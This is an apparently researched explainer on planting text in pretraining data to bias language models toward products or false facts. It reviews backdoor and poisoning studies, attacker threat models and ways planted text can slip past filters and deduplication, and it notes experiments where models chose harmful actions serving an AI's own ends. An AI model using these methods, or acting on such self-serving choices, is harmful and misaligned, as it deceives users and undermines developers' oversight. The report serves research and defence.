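# Steering a language model's opinions and product preferences by planting text in its pretraining data

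## What is untriggered pretraining poisoning?

Untriggered pretraining poisoning means planting text in the data a language model first learns from, to change how the finished model answers ordinary questions. Language models are the text-producing programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT. The change affects everyone who asks about the subject, because no secret phrase is needed to trigger it. Whoever plants the text may want to sell a product or sway opinion on a company, a policy or a country.

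Suppose a printer company fills the web with reviews, forum replies and question pages, all concluding that its printers jam less and use less ink than a rival's. Hardly any shoppers read them, but a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects them, and an AI developer includes the copies in the training text for its next model. When someone who has never seen those pages later asks the assistant which printer to buy for a small office, it recommends the company's. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this scenario on experimental models, with HP as the favoured brand and Epson as the rival.

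### From web text to assistant

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* puts one token at roughly three-quarters of an English word. Given a series of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a sentence, it picks a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation with the longer text.

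The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs real text through the model and shifts the weights so that, at each position, the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training pushes down the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

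which is small when the model gave high probability to what the text's author really wrote. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the author was right, or honest.

The text used for this stage is called the training corpus. Most developers disclose little about theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data and code behind its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pretraining corpus holds about 5.9 trillion tokens after filtering. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 76.1% of them, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04%. Developers of commercial models give less detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions datasets with trillions of tokens, and its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources: publicly available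 internet text, material from partner organisations, and material from users, human trainers and researchers.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Alignment training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model on example conversations with the desired answers. Preference fine-tuning follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. An older method trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant's weights to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a "midtraining"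 stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material, then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects *Olmo 3*'s figures, which are 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining for the smaller model and 45 billion tokens of post-training for the whole family, a ratio of about 130 to one. A team can inspect a good part of the example conversations used in post-training, but pretraining uses too many web pages for anyone to read.

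### How slanted text becomes a slanted answer

Suppose a corpus contains 100 passages that ask which of two printer brands is more reliable, and 50 answer in favour of each brand. A model that predicts this text well gives each brand a probability of 50%. If someone adds 150 passages that favour brand A, 200 of the 250 passages now favour it, so the best prediction for brand A rises to 80%. Pretraining moves the weights toward that prediction because it lowers the loss. When a user later asks a similar question, the model will probably recommend brand A.

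Real models combine what they learn from differently worded passages rather than keeping a tally like this one, so a preference learned from one set of questions can appear in answers to others. As in the arithmetic, a model "prefers" HP to Epson if it gives a higher probability to "HP makes more reliable printers than Epson" than to the same sentence with the names swapped. It can do this without reasoning about printers.

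The planted text does not have to look like a conversation with an assistant. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained some of their models on questions followed by answers, with no speaker labels. One example has a question about whether Boeing really offers better after-sales support than Airbus, followed by an answer saying that it does and praising Boeing's service network. In base models, these unlabelled texts shifted preferences about as much as labelled dialogues did.

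Those passages were still written as questions and answers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) moved further from that format in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on web text, and for some models they added machine-written news articles, research papers, stories and film summaries in which AI systems acted well or badly in risky situations. These documents made up about 1% of the total. The models were then tested on choices between two actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI system pursuing its own ends. The base model chose the harmful action 45% of the time when trained on ordinary web text alone, and 9% of the time when documents about well-behaved systems were added. The descriptions of how AI systems behave thus changed the model's own answers. This effect is known as out-of-context learning, in which a model applies statements from its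 training in settings where those statements do not appear.

The opposite documents, about badly behaved systems, raised the rate only from 45% to 51%, and did not raise it at all on questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no matching documents. So the same amount of text can have very different effects depending on whether it describes well-behaved or badly behaved systems. One percent of a corpus is also a lot of text, ten times the largest share that Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker.

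Alignment training comes after pretraining and may well include no printer comparisons. In that case, the developer has trained the assistant in how to answer, but the content of the answer still draws on pretraining. Experiments are needed to measure how much of a planted preference remains after alignment training.

### Backdoors, curated data and retrieval

Most research on poisoning concerns backdoors, in which a particular phrase, the trigger, switches on the planted behaviour. A typical backdoor makes the model produce gibberish whenever a certain string appears in the prompt. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker's aim as a high success rate with the trigger and unchanged behaviour without it. The usual tests can miss a backdoor that achieves this. Three of the four attacks that Zhang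 and colleagues tried used a trigger. The fourth, which they call belief manipulation, did not, and they note that it alters the model's behaviour globally.

Anyone can elicit an untriggered preference by asking the printer question, but it is hard to recognize as poisoning because the reply reads like an ordinary opinion. Gibberish is obviously a fault, whereas any reviewer might recommend HP over Epson, and a model trained on clean data may also favor one brand.

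The boundary with backdoors is blurred because a trigger can be a subject instead of a phrase. In one experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the model voices a negative view of AI when a prompt concerns artificial intelligence, even though the user asked for no opinion. One could also describe a planted printer preference as a backdoor triggered by the subject of printers. The useful test is whether ordinary users run into the behaviour when asking ordinary questions, which happens routinely when the trigger is a subject but almost never when it is a secret string.

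Attackers can also poison the data used in the alignment stages. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added preference pairs that rewarded favourable or unfavourable mentions of a chosen name, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or Shell, without using a trigger. They added 3,500 pairs to a dataset of 349,000 and 2,000 to one of 44,000, between 1% and 5% of each, and the resulting models mentioned the chosen name in the intended tone far more often. They say marketing teams would have a reason to try this. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a poisoned reasoning model learned from material on organic chemistry to mention the brand NordVPN in its answers.

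Poisoning at this stage is efficient because little other data competes with it, but the attacker needs access to a curated dataset, which the printer maker doesn't get by publishing web pages. Zhang and colleagues note that companies often check and curate their own alignment data by hand. Outsiders can still sometimes influence the data used at this stage, because many developers use public preference datasets, and the larger of the two in *Best-of-Venom* took its preferences from Reddit votes.

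Retrieval is another way to influence an assistant's answers. Many assistants look up web pages when a user asks a question and write the answer from what they find. A slanted page can sway the answer within days, but it doesn't change the model's weights, and its influence ends when the page disappears or drops out of the search results. By contrast, text learned in pretraining stays in the weights for the life of the model and comes with no link for the user to check.

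OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and search. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, and OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search answers. A third agent, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages when a user's request calls for them. A site owner can allow the search crawler and block the training crawler. If the owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so the same promotional page can influence answers through training or search. Someone who sees only a slanted recommendation cannot tell from its wording which of the two produced it. This matters for judging generative engine optimization (GEO), the business of getting brands into AI answers.

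### What the attacker can and cannot do

Researchers who study pretraining poisoning assume an attacker who can do little besides publish text. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can write documents with any content, up to a fixed share of the corpus. The documents are placed at random positions, so the attacker cannot make them appear late in training, when their effect might fade less. The attacker does not know the model's architecture or tokenizer and cannot control alignment training.

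The attacker also does not know the chat format, which is the set of special markers that developers use to separate the turns of a conversation. Planted dialogues with the right markers would resemble the conversations the assistant later has. To deny the attacker this advantage, Zhang and colleagues wrote the planted dialogues in the formats of five other models, all different from the format their own models used after alignment training.

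Their experiment puts the documents straight into the corpus. Graf and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, an ordinary web user who does not know which pages a crawler will visit and cannot see the developer's code, data or weights. This attacker can run publicly released filtering programs on a draft to see whether they would discard it. Any given text then has only some chance of reaching the corpus.

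Two measures describe how much text the attacker plants. The poison rate is the planted share of all pretraining tokens. At the 0.1% rate that Zhang and colleagues mostly used, the attacker plants one billion tokens, or about 750 million English words, for every trillion tokens in the corpus. The poison count is the absolute number of planted tokens or documents. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor using 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, in corpora of different sizes. It worked in both their smallest model, with 600 million weights, where the planted text made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, and their largest, with 13 billion, where it made up 0.00016%. An attacker needs more planted text for a larger corpus if success depends on the rate rather than the count. Their result concerns a backdoor, though, and a preference about printers may behave differently because it must compete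 with everything else written about them.

The attacker also faces a long delay. According to OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI*, each new generation of its models is trained from scratch on a new dataset, so text published today can affect only later models. Olmo 3's web crawls ended on 31 December 2024, and the report on the finished models came out in December 2025. A company that plants text may wait a year to learn whether it had any effect, and by then it can no longer correct the wording.

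### Marketing, advocacy and poisoning

Poisoning cannot be defined by how text changes a model during training, because planted text and ordinary text act through the same mechanism. For example, an HP copywriter could write "HP makes more reliable printers than Epson" on a product page. An owner whose printer has run for ten years could post the same sentence on a forum and mean it. An agency could post a thousand variants in the hope that a crawler collects them. The training objective is the same in all three cases, and the text shifts the model in the same direction.

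Graf and colleagues compare their attack to propaganda campaigns on social media, which also rely on mass posting through channels open to everyone. Their attack targets web crawlers rather than people, so the attacker may choose different sites and wording. But a campaign aimed at people also leaves text on the web, and that text may change a model without anyone planning it.

Developers themselves add text to pretraining data to change a model's behaviour. Tice and colleagues recommend doing this with documents about well-behaved AI systems, and they have published their data. Few people would call this poisoning, because the developer has chosen the material and outsiders can examine it.

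The cases differ in whether someone published the text to change a model's answers, and whether developers and readers can learn who was behind it. Both tests can be hard to apply. A copywriter who knows that crawlers collect text from the company's site may be writing for both customers and models. Disclosure is easier to verify on the live page, but a notice that a review is sponsored may not reach the model, because the programs that turn web pages into training text remove menus and other boilerplate around the main content.

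Zhang and colleagues expect most filters to miss planted text of this kind because it is normal English without the faults that filters look for. A filter strict enough to remove planted comparisons would also remove honest reviews. Evidence of intent has to come from outside the text, such as from payment records or accounts that post the same claim on hundreds of sites.

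## Can text planted in pretraining make a chatbot prefer a product?

Planted text can make a chatbot more likely to favour a product over its rival, at least in small models that have had little training. The first direct evidence is the belief-manipulation experiment that Zhang and colleagues released in October 2024 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Because pretraining is expensive, earlier studies of poisoning in large language models planted text in later training stages, or trained a finished model on it as a stand-in for pretraining. Zhang and colleagues pretrained their models from scratch, turned them into chatbots and tested which of two rivals each chatbot favoured.

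### The planted comparisons

The models follow the design of OLMo, the forerunner of Olmo 3, and come in five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion weights. Each was pretrained on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the open corpus used to train the original OLMo models. At a poison rate of 0.1%, about 100 million of those tokens were planted.

To write the planted text, Zhang and colleagues drew up 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs for factual comparisons. The product pairs included Citroen and Renault, Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, and Fitbit and Garmin. They picked which product in each pair to promote at random, so the experiment did not systematically back the brand that ordinary text already favours. In the factual pairs they always promoted the wrong answer, such as that Europe is larger than Africa or that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. A model cannot come to favour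 those answers by learning more about geography.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote 50 questions for each pair and two answers to each question, one favouring each side. Forty questions went into the corpus with the answer that favoured the promoted entity, and the other ten were held out for testing. In one planted dialogue, the user asks whether Citroen or Renault offers better roadside assistance programs, and the assistant replies in a single sentence that Citroen does.

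The hundred pairs have 4,000 planted dialogues in total, far too few to fill 100 million tokens without repetition. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models for each of their four attacks, so all hundred pairs appear to have shared the 100 million tokens. If the tokens were split evenly, each pair would get a million and each dialogue 25,000, enough for about 500 copies of a 50-token dialogue.

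The copies used the chat formats of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Falcon. OLMo's own turn markers are special tokens that ordinary text on a web page cannot produce.

Zhang and colleagues aligned the models by following the recipe for Meta's Llama 3 models. For SFT, they used OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, to make the models helpful, and the preferred replies from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, to make them safe. Some of the preferred replies were unsafe, so they removed those with an automatic classifier. They then ran DPO on the same two datasets. For comparison, they put models pretrained without planted text through the same stages.

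### The preference score

A chatbot's free-text answers vary in wording and often hedge, which makes them awkward to count. The experiment avoids this by comparing the probabilities of two fixed answers. Let $x$ be a held-out question, $y^+$ the answer that favours the promoted entity, and $y^-$ the same answer with the names swapped. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The preference score is the share of comparisons that the promoted entity wins:

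$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\log p(y_i^+ \mid x_i) > \log p(y_i^- \mid x_i)\right],$$

where the term after the sum is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. With 50 pairs and ten held-out questions for each, $N$ is 500 for products and 500 for facts.

Suppose a held-out question asks whether Citroen or Renault makes more comfortable seats. The two fixed answers are "Citroen makes more comfortable seats than Renault" and "Renault makes more comfortable seats than Citroen". The log-probabilities below are invented.

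| Model | Citroen answer | Renault answer | Difference | Win for Citroen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −6.5 | −6.3 | −0.2 | No |
| Slightly tilted | −5.9 | −6.5 | +0.6 | Yes |
| Strongly tilted | −1.0 | −9.0 | +8.0 | Yes |

The Citroen answer is about 1.8 times ($e^{0.6}$) as probable as the Renault answer in the second row and about 3,000 times as probable in the third, but each row counts as one win. If Citroen wins five of the ten Citroen questions with the clean model and seven with a poisoned model, the score for the pair rises from 50% to 70%, a measured effect of 20 percentage points.

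Because the two answers contain the same words, neither scores higher for being shorter or simpler. But a model may still be more likely to start a sentence with a well-known name, so a clean model may not score exactly 50%. In a 2026 replication with three of the same pairs, Graf and colleagues found that clean models had average scores of 51% to 57%. Subtracting the clean model's score removes most of the well-known name's advantage.

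The score does not measure how often a user would see the recommendation. In the second row of the table, the model would write the exact Citroen sentence about 2.7 times in a thousand and the Renault sentence about 1.5 times. More than 99% of its replies would be something else, perhaps that both brands make good seats or that it depends on the car. A model can pass the test on every question and still never write the recommendation in free text. The test questions also name both brands. A real shopper may just ask for a comfortable family car, and a model that passes may not mention Citroen in its reply.

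Word order is another weakness. In the printed examples, the winning answer names the promoted entity first and the losing answer names it last. A model that had only learned to write "Citroen" before "Renault" would score well without associating Citroen with anything good. Including some negative sentences in the test, such as "Citroen makes less comfortable seats than Renault", would show whether this had happened.

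### Results after SFT and DPO

The poisoned chatbots favoured the promoted products and the false factual claims more often than the clean ones did, both after SFT alone and after SFT followed by DPO. Zhang and colleagues describe this bias as consistent and count the attack among the three of their four that persisted through alignment training. By "persisted" they mean that the poisoned models still differed measurably from the clean ones after both stages, however small the difference.

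They published these results as bar charts without a table of values. The scale for the increase over clean models ends at 25 percentage points for both products and facts, so the planted text seems to have changed the winner in at most about a quarter of the comparisons, on balance. Their triggered gibberish attack made models answer up to 100% of prompts with gibberish. The two percentages measure different things, and a product score that starts near 50% can rise by only about 50 points, but the planted dialogues still fell well short of making the promoted product win every time.

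Larger models were neither clearly easier nor clearly harder to steer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that incomplete training may have hidden a pattern. The study's design also makes a pattern hard to detect, because all five sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, or about 165 tokens per weight for the smallest model and 14 for the largest. Any comparison of sizes therefore also compares how thoroughly the models were trained. There is also little evidence of how much chance affected the results. The planned release of 105 saved models covers seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three training stages, which is enough for only one pretraining run per setting and size.

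Zhang and colleagues chart results only for the aligned chatbots. For base models they give samples of text instead, arguing that attacks aimed at conversations are hard to measure in a model that has not yet learned to converse. Their results therefore show that a preference remained after alignment training, but not how much the training weakened it.

In one sample, the 7-billion-weight base model was asked whether Epson printers suit high-volume printing better than HP printers, a question that was not among the planted ones. It replied that Epson's printers are capable, but continued, "I would argue that HP printers are a better choice", crediting HP with a wider range of models and more versatility in paper handling and ink management. This reply is much closer to what a marketer would want than a favorable log-probability. It also mentions Epson first and still recommends HP, so the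 model had learned more than to put HP's name first.

A second sample shows a factual error after both SFT and DPO. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-weight chatbot answers that Texas is slightly smaller, and gives areas of 121,500 square miles for Texas and 126,500 for California. Texas is actually larger by roughly 100,000 square miles. The made-up figures support the planted conclusion and could make the error more convincing to a user.

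Both samples show that a planted preference can appear in free text. They are illustrations chosen for a paper, so they don't show how often this happens, and the printer reply comes from a model that had not yet gone through alignment training. The experiment did not count product recommendations in finished chatbots' free-text answers.

General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences in performance between poisoned and clean models on the eight tests they ran, which cover subjects such as school science and everyday reasoning but include no questions about Citroen.

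### The 0.001% result concerns gibberish

The paper's abstract also reports an attack that persists at a poison rate of 0.001%, but that figure is for the denial-of-service attack, not product promotion. The denial-of-service attack is a backdoor that makes the chatbot produce gibberish. In each planted dialogue, the user message contains a trigger and the reply is random characters. To measure success, Zhang and colleagues scored the chatbot's replies with another language model and counted a reply as gibberish if its tokens were, on average, less than 1% probable.

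The researchers chose this attack for the low-rate runs because it was their strongest and each pretraining run was expensive. They trained models of every size at 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. The attack clearly worked at 0.001% and above, and it did about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. They tested product preferences only at 0.1%, which is 100 times the 0.001% given in the abstract.

The threshold for making a model produce gibberish is a poor guide to the threshold for planting a preference, because a preference has to compete with other text about the two brands. The threshold also depends on the behaviour being taught. At 0.1%, the jailbreaking attack, which uses a trigger to get answers to harmful requests, failed. The October 2024 version said safety training had overwritten the attack, but the ICLR version explains that the models could not reliably produce coherent harmful answers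 even before safety training. A one-sentence product comparison is probably harder to learn than random characters but easier than a coherent harmful answer.

The 0.1% rate covers all hundred pairs, so it doesn't show how much text is needed to promote one product. If the pairs shared the budget equally, the Citroen dialogues made up about 0.001% of the corpus, which happens to match the gibberish figure. A car maker with one rival might then need far less than 0.1%. It might need more than that estimate suggests, though, because a hundred sets of similar dialogues could also have taught the model the general form of a one-sided comparison, making each preference easier to learn. The experiment didn't plant one pair on its own or vary the rate, so it can't separate these possibilities.

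### Weak models and familiar questions

The held-out questions were new, but they were about pairs the models had already seen. A high score for Citroen shows that praise for its roadside assistance and other qualities can carry over to a question about, say, its seats. This is useful to an advertiser, who cannot foresee every question. Whether the praise would help Citroen against Peugeot, or in a list of ten car makers, remains untested. GPT-4o wrote all 50 questions about each pair, so some of the 10 held-out questions may be close paraphrases of the 40 that the model had seen.

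The planted text also had the same format as the test, a question that names two rivals followed by an answer that picks one. If a company instead filled the web with reviews, press releases and buying guides, the model would have the harder task of using that material to answer a direct comparison. The experiment shows that planted dialogues can shift later dialogues, but it did not test planted text in any other form.

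The models were weak. They were trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo training run. The 7-billion-weight model averaged 51% on the eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of the same size and 56% for the fully trained model with 1 billion weights. It scored 25%, no better than guessing, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly offer four choices.

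Zhang and colleagues consider the loss of ability small enough that their models reasonably approximate fully trained ones. That is fair for testing whether the attack can work at all. The approximation is less convincing as a guide to the strength of the effect, especially for facts, because a model that has barely learned the height of Everest has little knowledge to counteract a false claim about it. Longer training could also help the attacker, because at a fixed poison rate a run twenty times as long contains twenty times as much planted text, although the amount of other text grows equally.

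The researchers acknowledge that their work only approximates industrial-scale pretraining and that the effect of model size is an open question. They ask for experiments on how the length of training changes an attack's strength, and suggest that developers plant harmless test poisons in their own large pretraining runs to find out.

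## How much planted text does it take?

The answer depends on whether the effect is determined by the planted text's share of the corpus (the poison rate) or by its total amount (the poison count). Suppose an attacker can shift a model's preference by planting 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, or 0.001% of the total. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, the attacker would need a thousand novels' worth of text if the rate matters, but still only one novel's worth if the count matters. In the second case, a larger corpus gives a developer no protection.

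### Evidence from triggers

The main evidence for the count comes from Souly and colleagues, who planted a backdoor with 250 documents. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for getting the most from a fixed computing budget. Each planted document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They planted 100, 250 or 500 of these documents and ran every setting three times, training 72 models in all.

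The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so gibberish scores very high. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 planted documents, the rise passed 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work at any size.

Larger models in this experiment also had larger corpora. A larger model can learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution by clean text. To check, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of clean text, and the attack worked about as well. In a second experiment, they continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted a trigger that switches its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%,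 and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on.

The figure of 250 does not hold for every behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behaviour, in which a trigger makes an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. They planted 100 million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. Given 32 attempts at each test prompt, their model with 4 billion weights issued the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for a model with 600 million weights. Both models were trained with the same number and proportion of planted tokens, so model size matters too.

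Clean text can even help an attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Google's Gemma-3-4b-it on 15,000 poisoned examples alone failed to teach it to answer in German when it saw a trigger. After fine-tuning on 2,500 poisoned examples mixed with 97,500 clean ones, the model did so 92% of the time, though that figure comes from a single run. Fine-tuning a finished model differs from pretraining, but neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the data explains this result on its own.

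### Why opinions may be different

A planted opinion competes with what other people write about the same brands, and a larger corpus contains more of that text. A trigger doesn't have this competition because nobody else writes it.

The tally of printer comparisons used earlier makes the difference concrete. Suppose ordinary web text contains $c$ comparisons of the two brands per token, half of them favouring each brand, and an attacker adds $k$ passages favouring brand A to a corpus of $D$ tokens. The share of comparisons that favour A is then

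$$p = \frac{cD/2 + k}{cD + k} = \frac{c/2 + k/D}{c + k/D}.$$

Corpus size matters only through $k/D$, the poison rate measured in passages. In the earlier example, adding 150 planted passages to 100 ordinary comparisons raised the share from 50% to 80%. A corpus a hundred times as large would have 10,000 ordinary comparisons, and the same 150 passages would raise the share only to 50.7%. For a trigger, $c$ is zero and $p$ is 1 whatever the corpus size.

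So a tally predicts that backdoor triggers depend on the number of planted documents, while opinions depend on the proportion of planted text. But by the same formula, a single document would be enough to plant a backdoor, and Souly and colleagues failed to plant one with 100.

### One preference at a time

Graf and colleagues tested how much text is needed to plant a single preference. They used three of the hundred pairs that Zhang and colleagues had planted together, promoting Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they hand-wrote 60 short questions with answers, each giving a different reason to prefer the promoted entity, such as safety, cost or comfort. They planted 40 and kept 20 for testing.

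They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on web text from Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. They used about 40 tokens per weight, so the corpora ranged from 2.6 billion to 52 billion tokens. Each poisoned model received planted text about only one pair, at a rate of 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1%. They tested the models with the same preference score that Zhang and colleagues used.

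Without planted text, the base model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the promoted entity in 52.5% of comparisons. That score rose by 11.2 percentage points at the lowest rate of planted text, 18.7 at the middle rate and 19.0 at the highest, so the last tenfold increase added only 0.3 points. These scores were measured before supervised fine-tuning, which removed most of the shift in the larger models.

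Graf and colleagues report their results by poison rate, not by number of planted tokens. The table sorts their 15 base-model results by number of planted tokens, calculated for this report by multiplying each poison rate by the published corpus size. The last column estimates how many times each of the 40 texts appeared, assuming 50 tokens per text.

| Planted tokens | Weights | Poison rate | Rise in score (points) | Copies of each text |
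|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65M | 0.001% | 3.0 | 13 |
| 60,000 | 150M | 0.001% | 4.7 | 30 |
| 104,000 | 260M | 0.001% | 6.5 | 52 |
| 260,000 | 65M | 0.01% | 9.5 | 130 |
| 284,000 | 709M | 0.001% | 11.1 | 140 |
| 520,000 | 1.3B | 0.001% | 11.2 | 260 |
| 600,000 | 150M | 0.01% | 16.0 | 300 |
| 1.0 million | 260M | 0.01% | 15.1 | 520 |
| 2.6 million | 65M | 0.1% | 18.6 | 1,300 |
| 2.8 million | 709M | 0.01% | 17.6 | 1,400 |
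| 5.2 million | 1.3B | 0.01% | 18.7 | 2,600 |
| 6.0 million | 150M | 0.1% | 20.1 | 3,000 |
| 10.4 million | 260M | 0.1% | 19.6 | 5,200 |
| 28.4 million | 709M | 0.1% | 20.7 | 14,000 |
| 52 million | 1.3B | 0.1% | 19.0 | 26,000 |

The score rises closely in line with the number of planted tokens, even though the rates vary in no consistent order. Up to about 2.6 million tokens, each tenfold increase adds very roughly 8 points. After that the effect levels off near 20.

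The models with 65 million and 709 million weights best show the difference between the planted text's share of the training data and its token count, because the larger model had about 11 times as much training text. When the share was 0.001% for both, the rise was 8.1 points greater in the larger model. When the counts were nearly equal, at 260,000 tokens for the smaller model and 284,000 for the larger, the gap was 1.6 points, although the shares differed by a factor of ten. If the share decided the outcome, the gap should have been smaller when the shares were equal.

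One comparison between models given similar amounts of planted text fits less well. The score of the model with 1.3 billion weights rose by 11.2 points on 520,000 planted tokens, while that of the model with 150 million rose by 16.0 on 600,000. The larger model's extra clean text may have diluted the effect, or the difference may be noise. Each score averages 60 questions, 20 for each of three pairs. If the questions were independent, a score near 70% would have a standard error of about 6 points. Graf and colleagues report the averages without error bars.

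The pattern is based on only three pairs and five small models. Graf and colleagues tested their less conspicuous formats only at 0.1%, so the pattern is also limited to planted text with "User" and "Assistant" labels, the format that a developer can most easily filter out. Every model had the same number of tokens per weight, so it is unclear whether clean text has no effect on the attack or weakens it while larger models compensate by learning faster. This distinction makes no practical difference to an attacker as long as models and corpora keep growing together.

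Going by the tally, opinions should follow the rate, but these follow the count, perhaps because ordinary web text often mentions Citroen and Renault but seldom compares them on rough roads. In a corpus of a few billion tokens, the planted answers may have had little direct competition, which would make the preference behave more like a trigger.

The plateau is also hard to interpret. The score levelled off at about 72%, well below the maximum of 100%, so it still had room to rise. Forty texts may contain only a limited amount that carries over to new questions, however many copies the model is trained on. Or the extra copies may have strengthened preferences that had already formed, which would not show up in a count of wins.

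### Repeated text

The millions of planted tokens in these experiments came mostly from repeating short texts. Graf and colleagues report an average of 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, for the question-and-answer texts in their filtering tests, and the printed examples of the training texts are of similar length. A full set of 40 texts is therefore about 2,000 tokens, and each text has to appear about 1,300 times to fill 2.6 million tokens. Their appendix mentions 20 variants per pair, while the main text has 60. With fewer distinct texts, each would appear more often.

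Repetition on this scale matters because developers deduplicate their corpora, removing repeated material before training. A program that looks for identical documents would keep the same comment under 1,300 different articles, since no two pages are alike. A program that compares passages could reduce the 1,300 copies to one, leaving about 2,000 planted tokens in all. That is less than a tenth of the smallest amount in the table, which moved the score by 3 points.

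An attacker could respond by having a language model write thousands of differently worded versions. This might work better than copying, because a model trained on varied wording is less likely to memorise particular sentences and more likely to learn the claim they share. Graf and colleagues did not compare the two. The table shows the effect of many copies of a few texts, and the same number of tokens of newly written text may have a different effect.

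### Planting false facts in a trained model

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) used more varied text to study continual pretraining, in which a developer updates an existing model by training it on new text. They tried to overwrite 52 well-established facts in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 500 million to 7 billion weights. They paired each fact with a plausible error, such as Marseille as the capital of France or 78 as the atomic number of gold. The planted texts imitated social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news stories, forum posts and academic prose. The abstract of the 2025 version also mentions "aggressive deduplication" of the planted material.

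The new training text consisted entirely of passages about the chosen facts, and the proportion of false passages varied. This proportion differs from a poison rate because there was no unrelated text. When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% false, they gave it 27–33% of the time. At 90% or more, models of every size gave it more than 55% of the time, and the largest model reached about 64%. The share of unclear answers changed little, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones.

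A model's preferences would stay steady over several checkpoints (copies saved during training) and then shift quickly toward the false answers. Churina and colleagues suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure passes a threshold. Their method may explain part of this suddenness, because they too recorded only which answer was more probable. A difference in log-probability that fell steadily from +3 to −3 would register as no change until it crossed zero.

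When every passage was false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues equate this with roughly 100,000 tokens, but their appendix lists 1,024 tokens per step, which would bring the total to as much as a million. The number of passages is a more reliable measure. At four sequences per step, and assuming one passage per sequence, the models had trained on about 4,000 false passages by then, or 77 per fact.

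The number of false passages alone doesn't explain every result. A full run lasted 12,000 steps, or about 48,000 passages, so a model trained on 10% false passages saw about 4,800 of them. That was more than it took to produce a visible shift when every passage was false, yet the model still gave the false answer less than a tenth of the time. The nine true passages for every false one seem to have cancelled most of the effect, as the tally predicts. The preferences in Graf and colleagues' study may have followed the count only because nobody was planting competing answers for Renault.

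The unusual training data damaged these models. After more than 1,000 steps on false text, their justifications for the false answers broke down into fragments and repeated phrases. Their scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell sharply, whereas similar training on true text lowered them only slightly. A developer updating a commercial model would mix in far more ordinary text and would probably notice such damage. The experiment shows that a few dozen varied passages per fact can begin to overturn what a model has already learned, but only under conditions that strongly favour the attacker.

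### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues planted false medical articles in The Pile, a public collection of training text, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their main finding, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation produced a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content. The planted text consisted of 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. The team had generated 150,000 medical articles in 24 hours.

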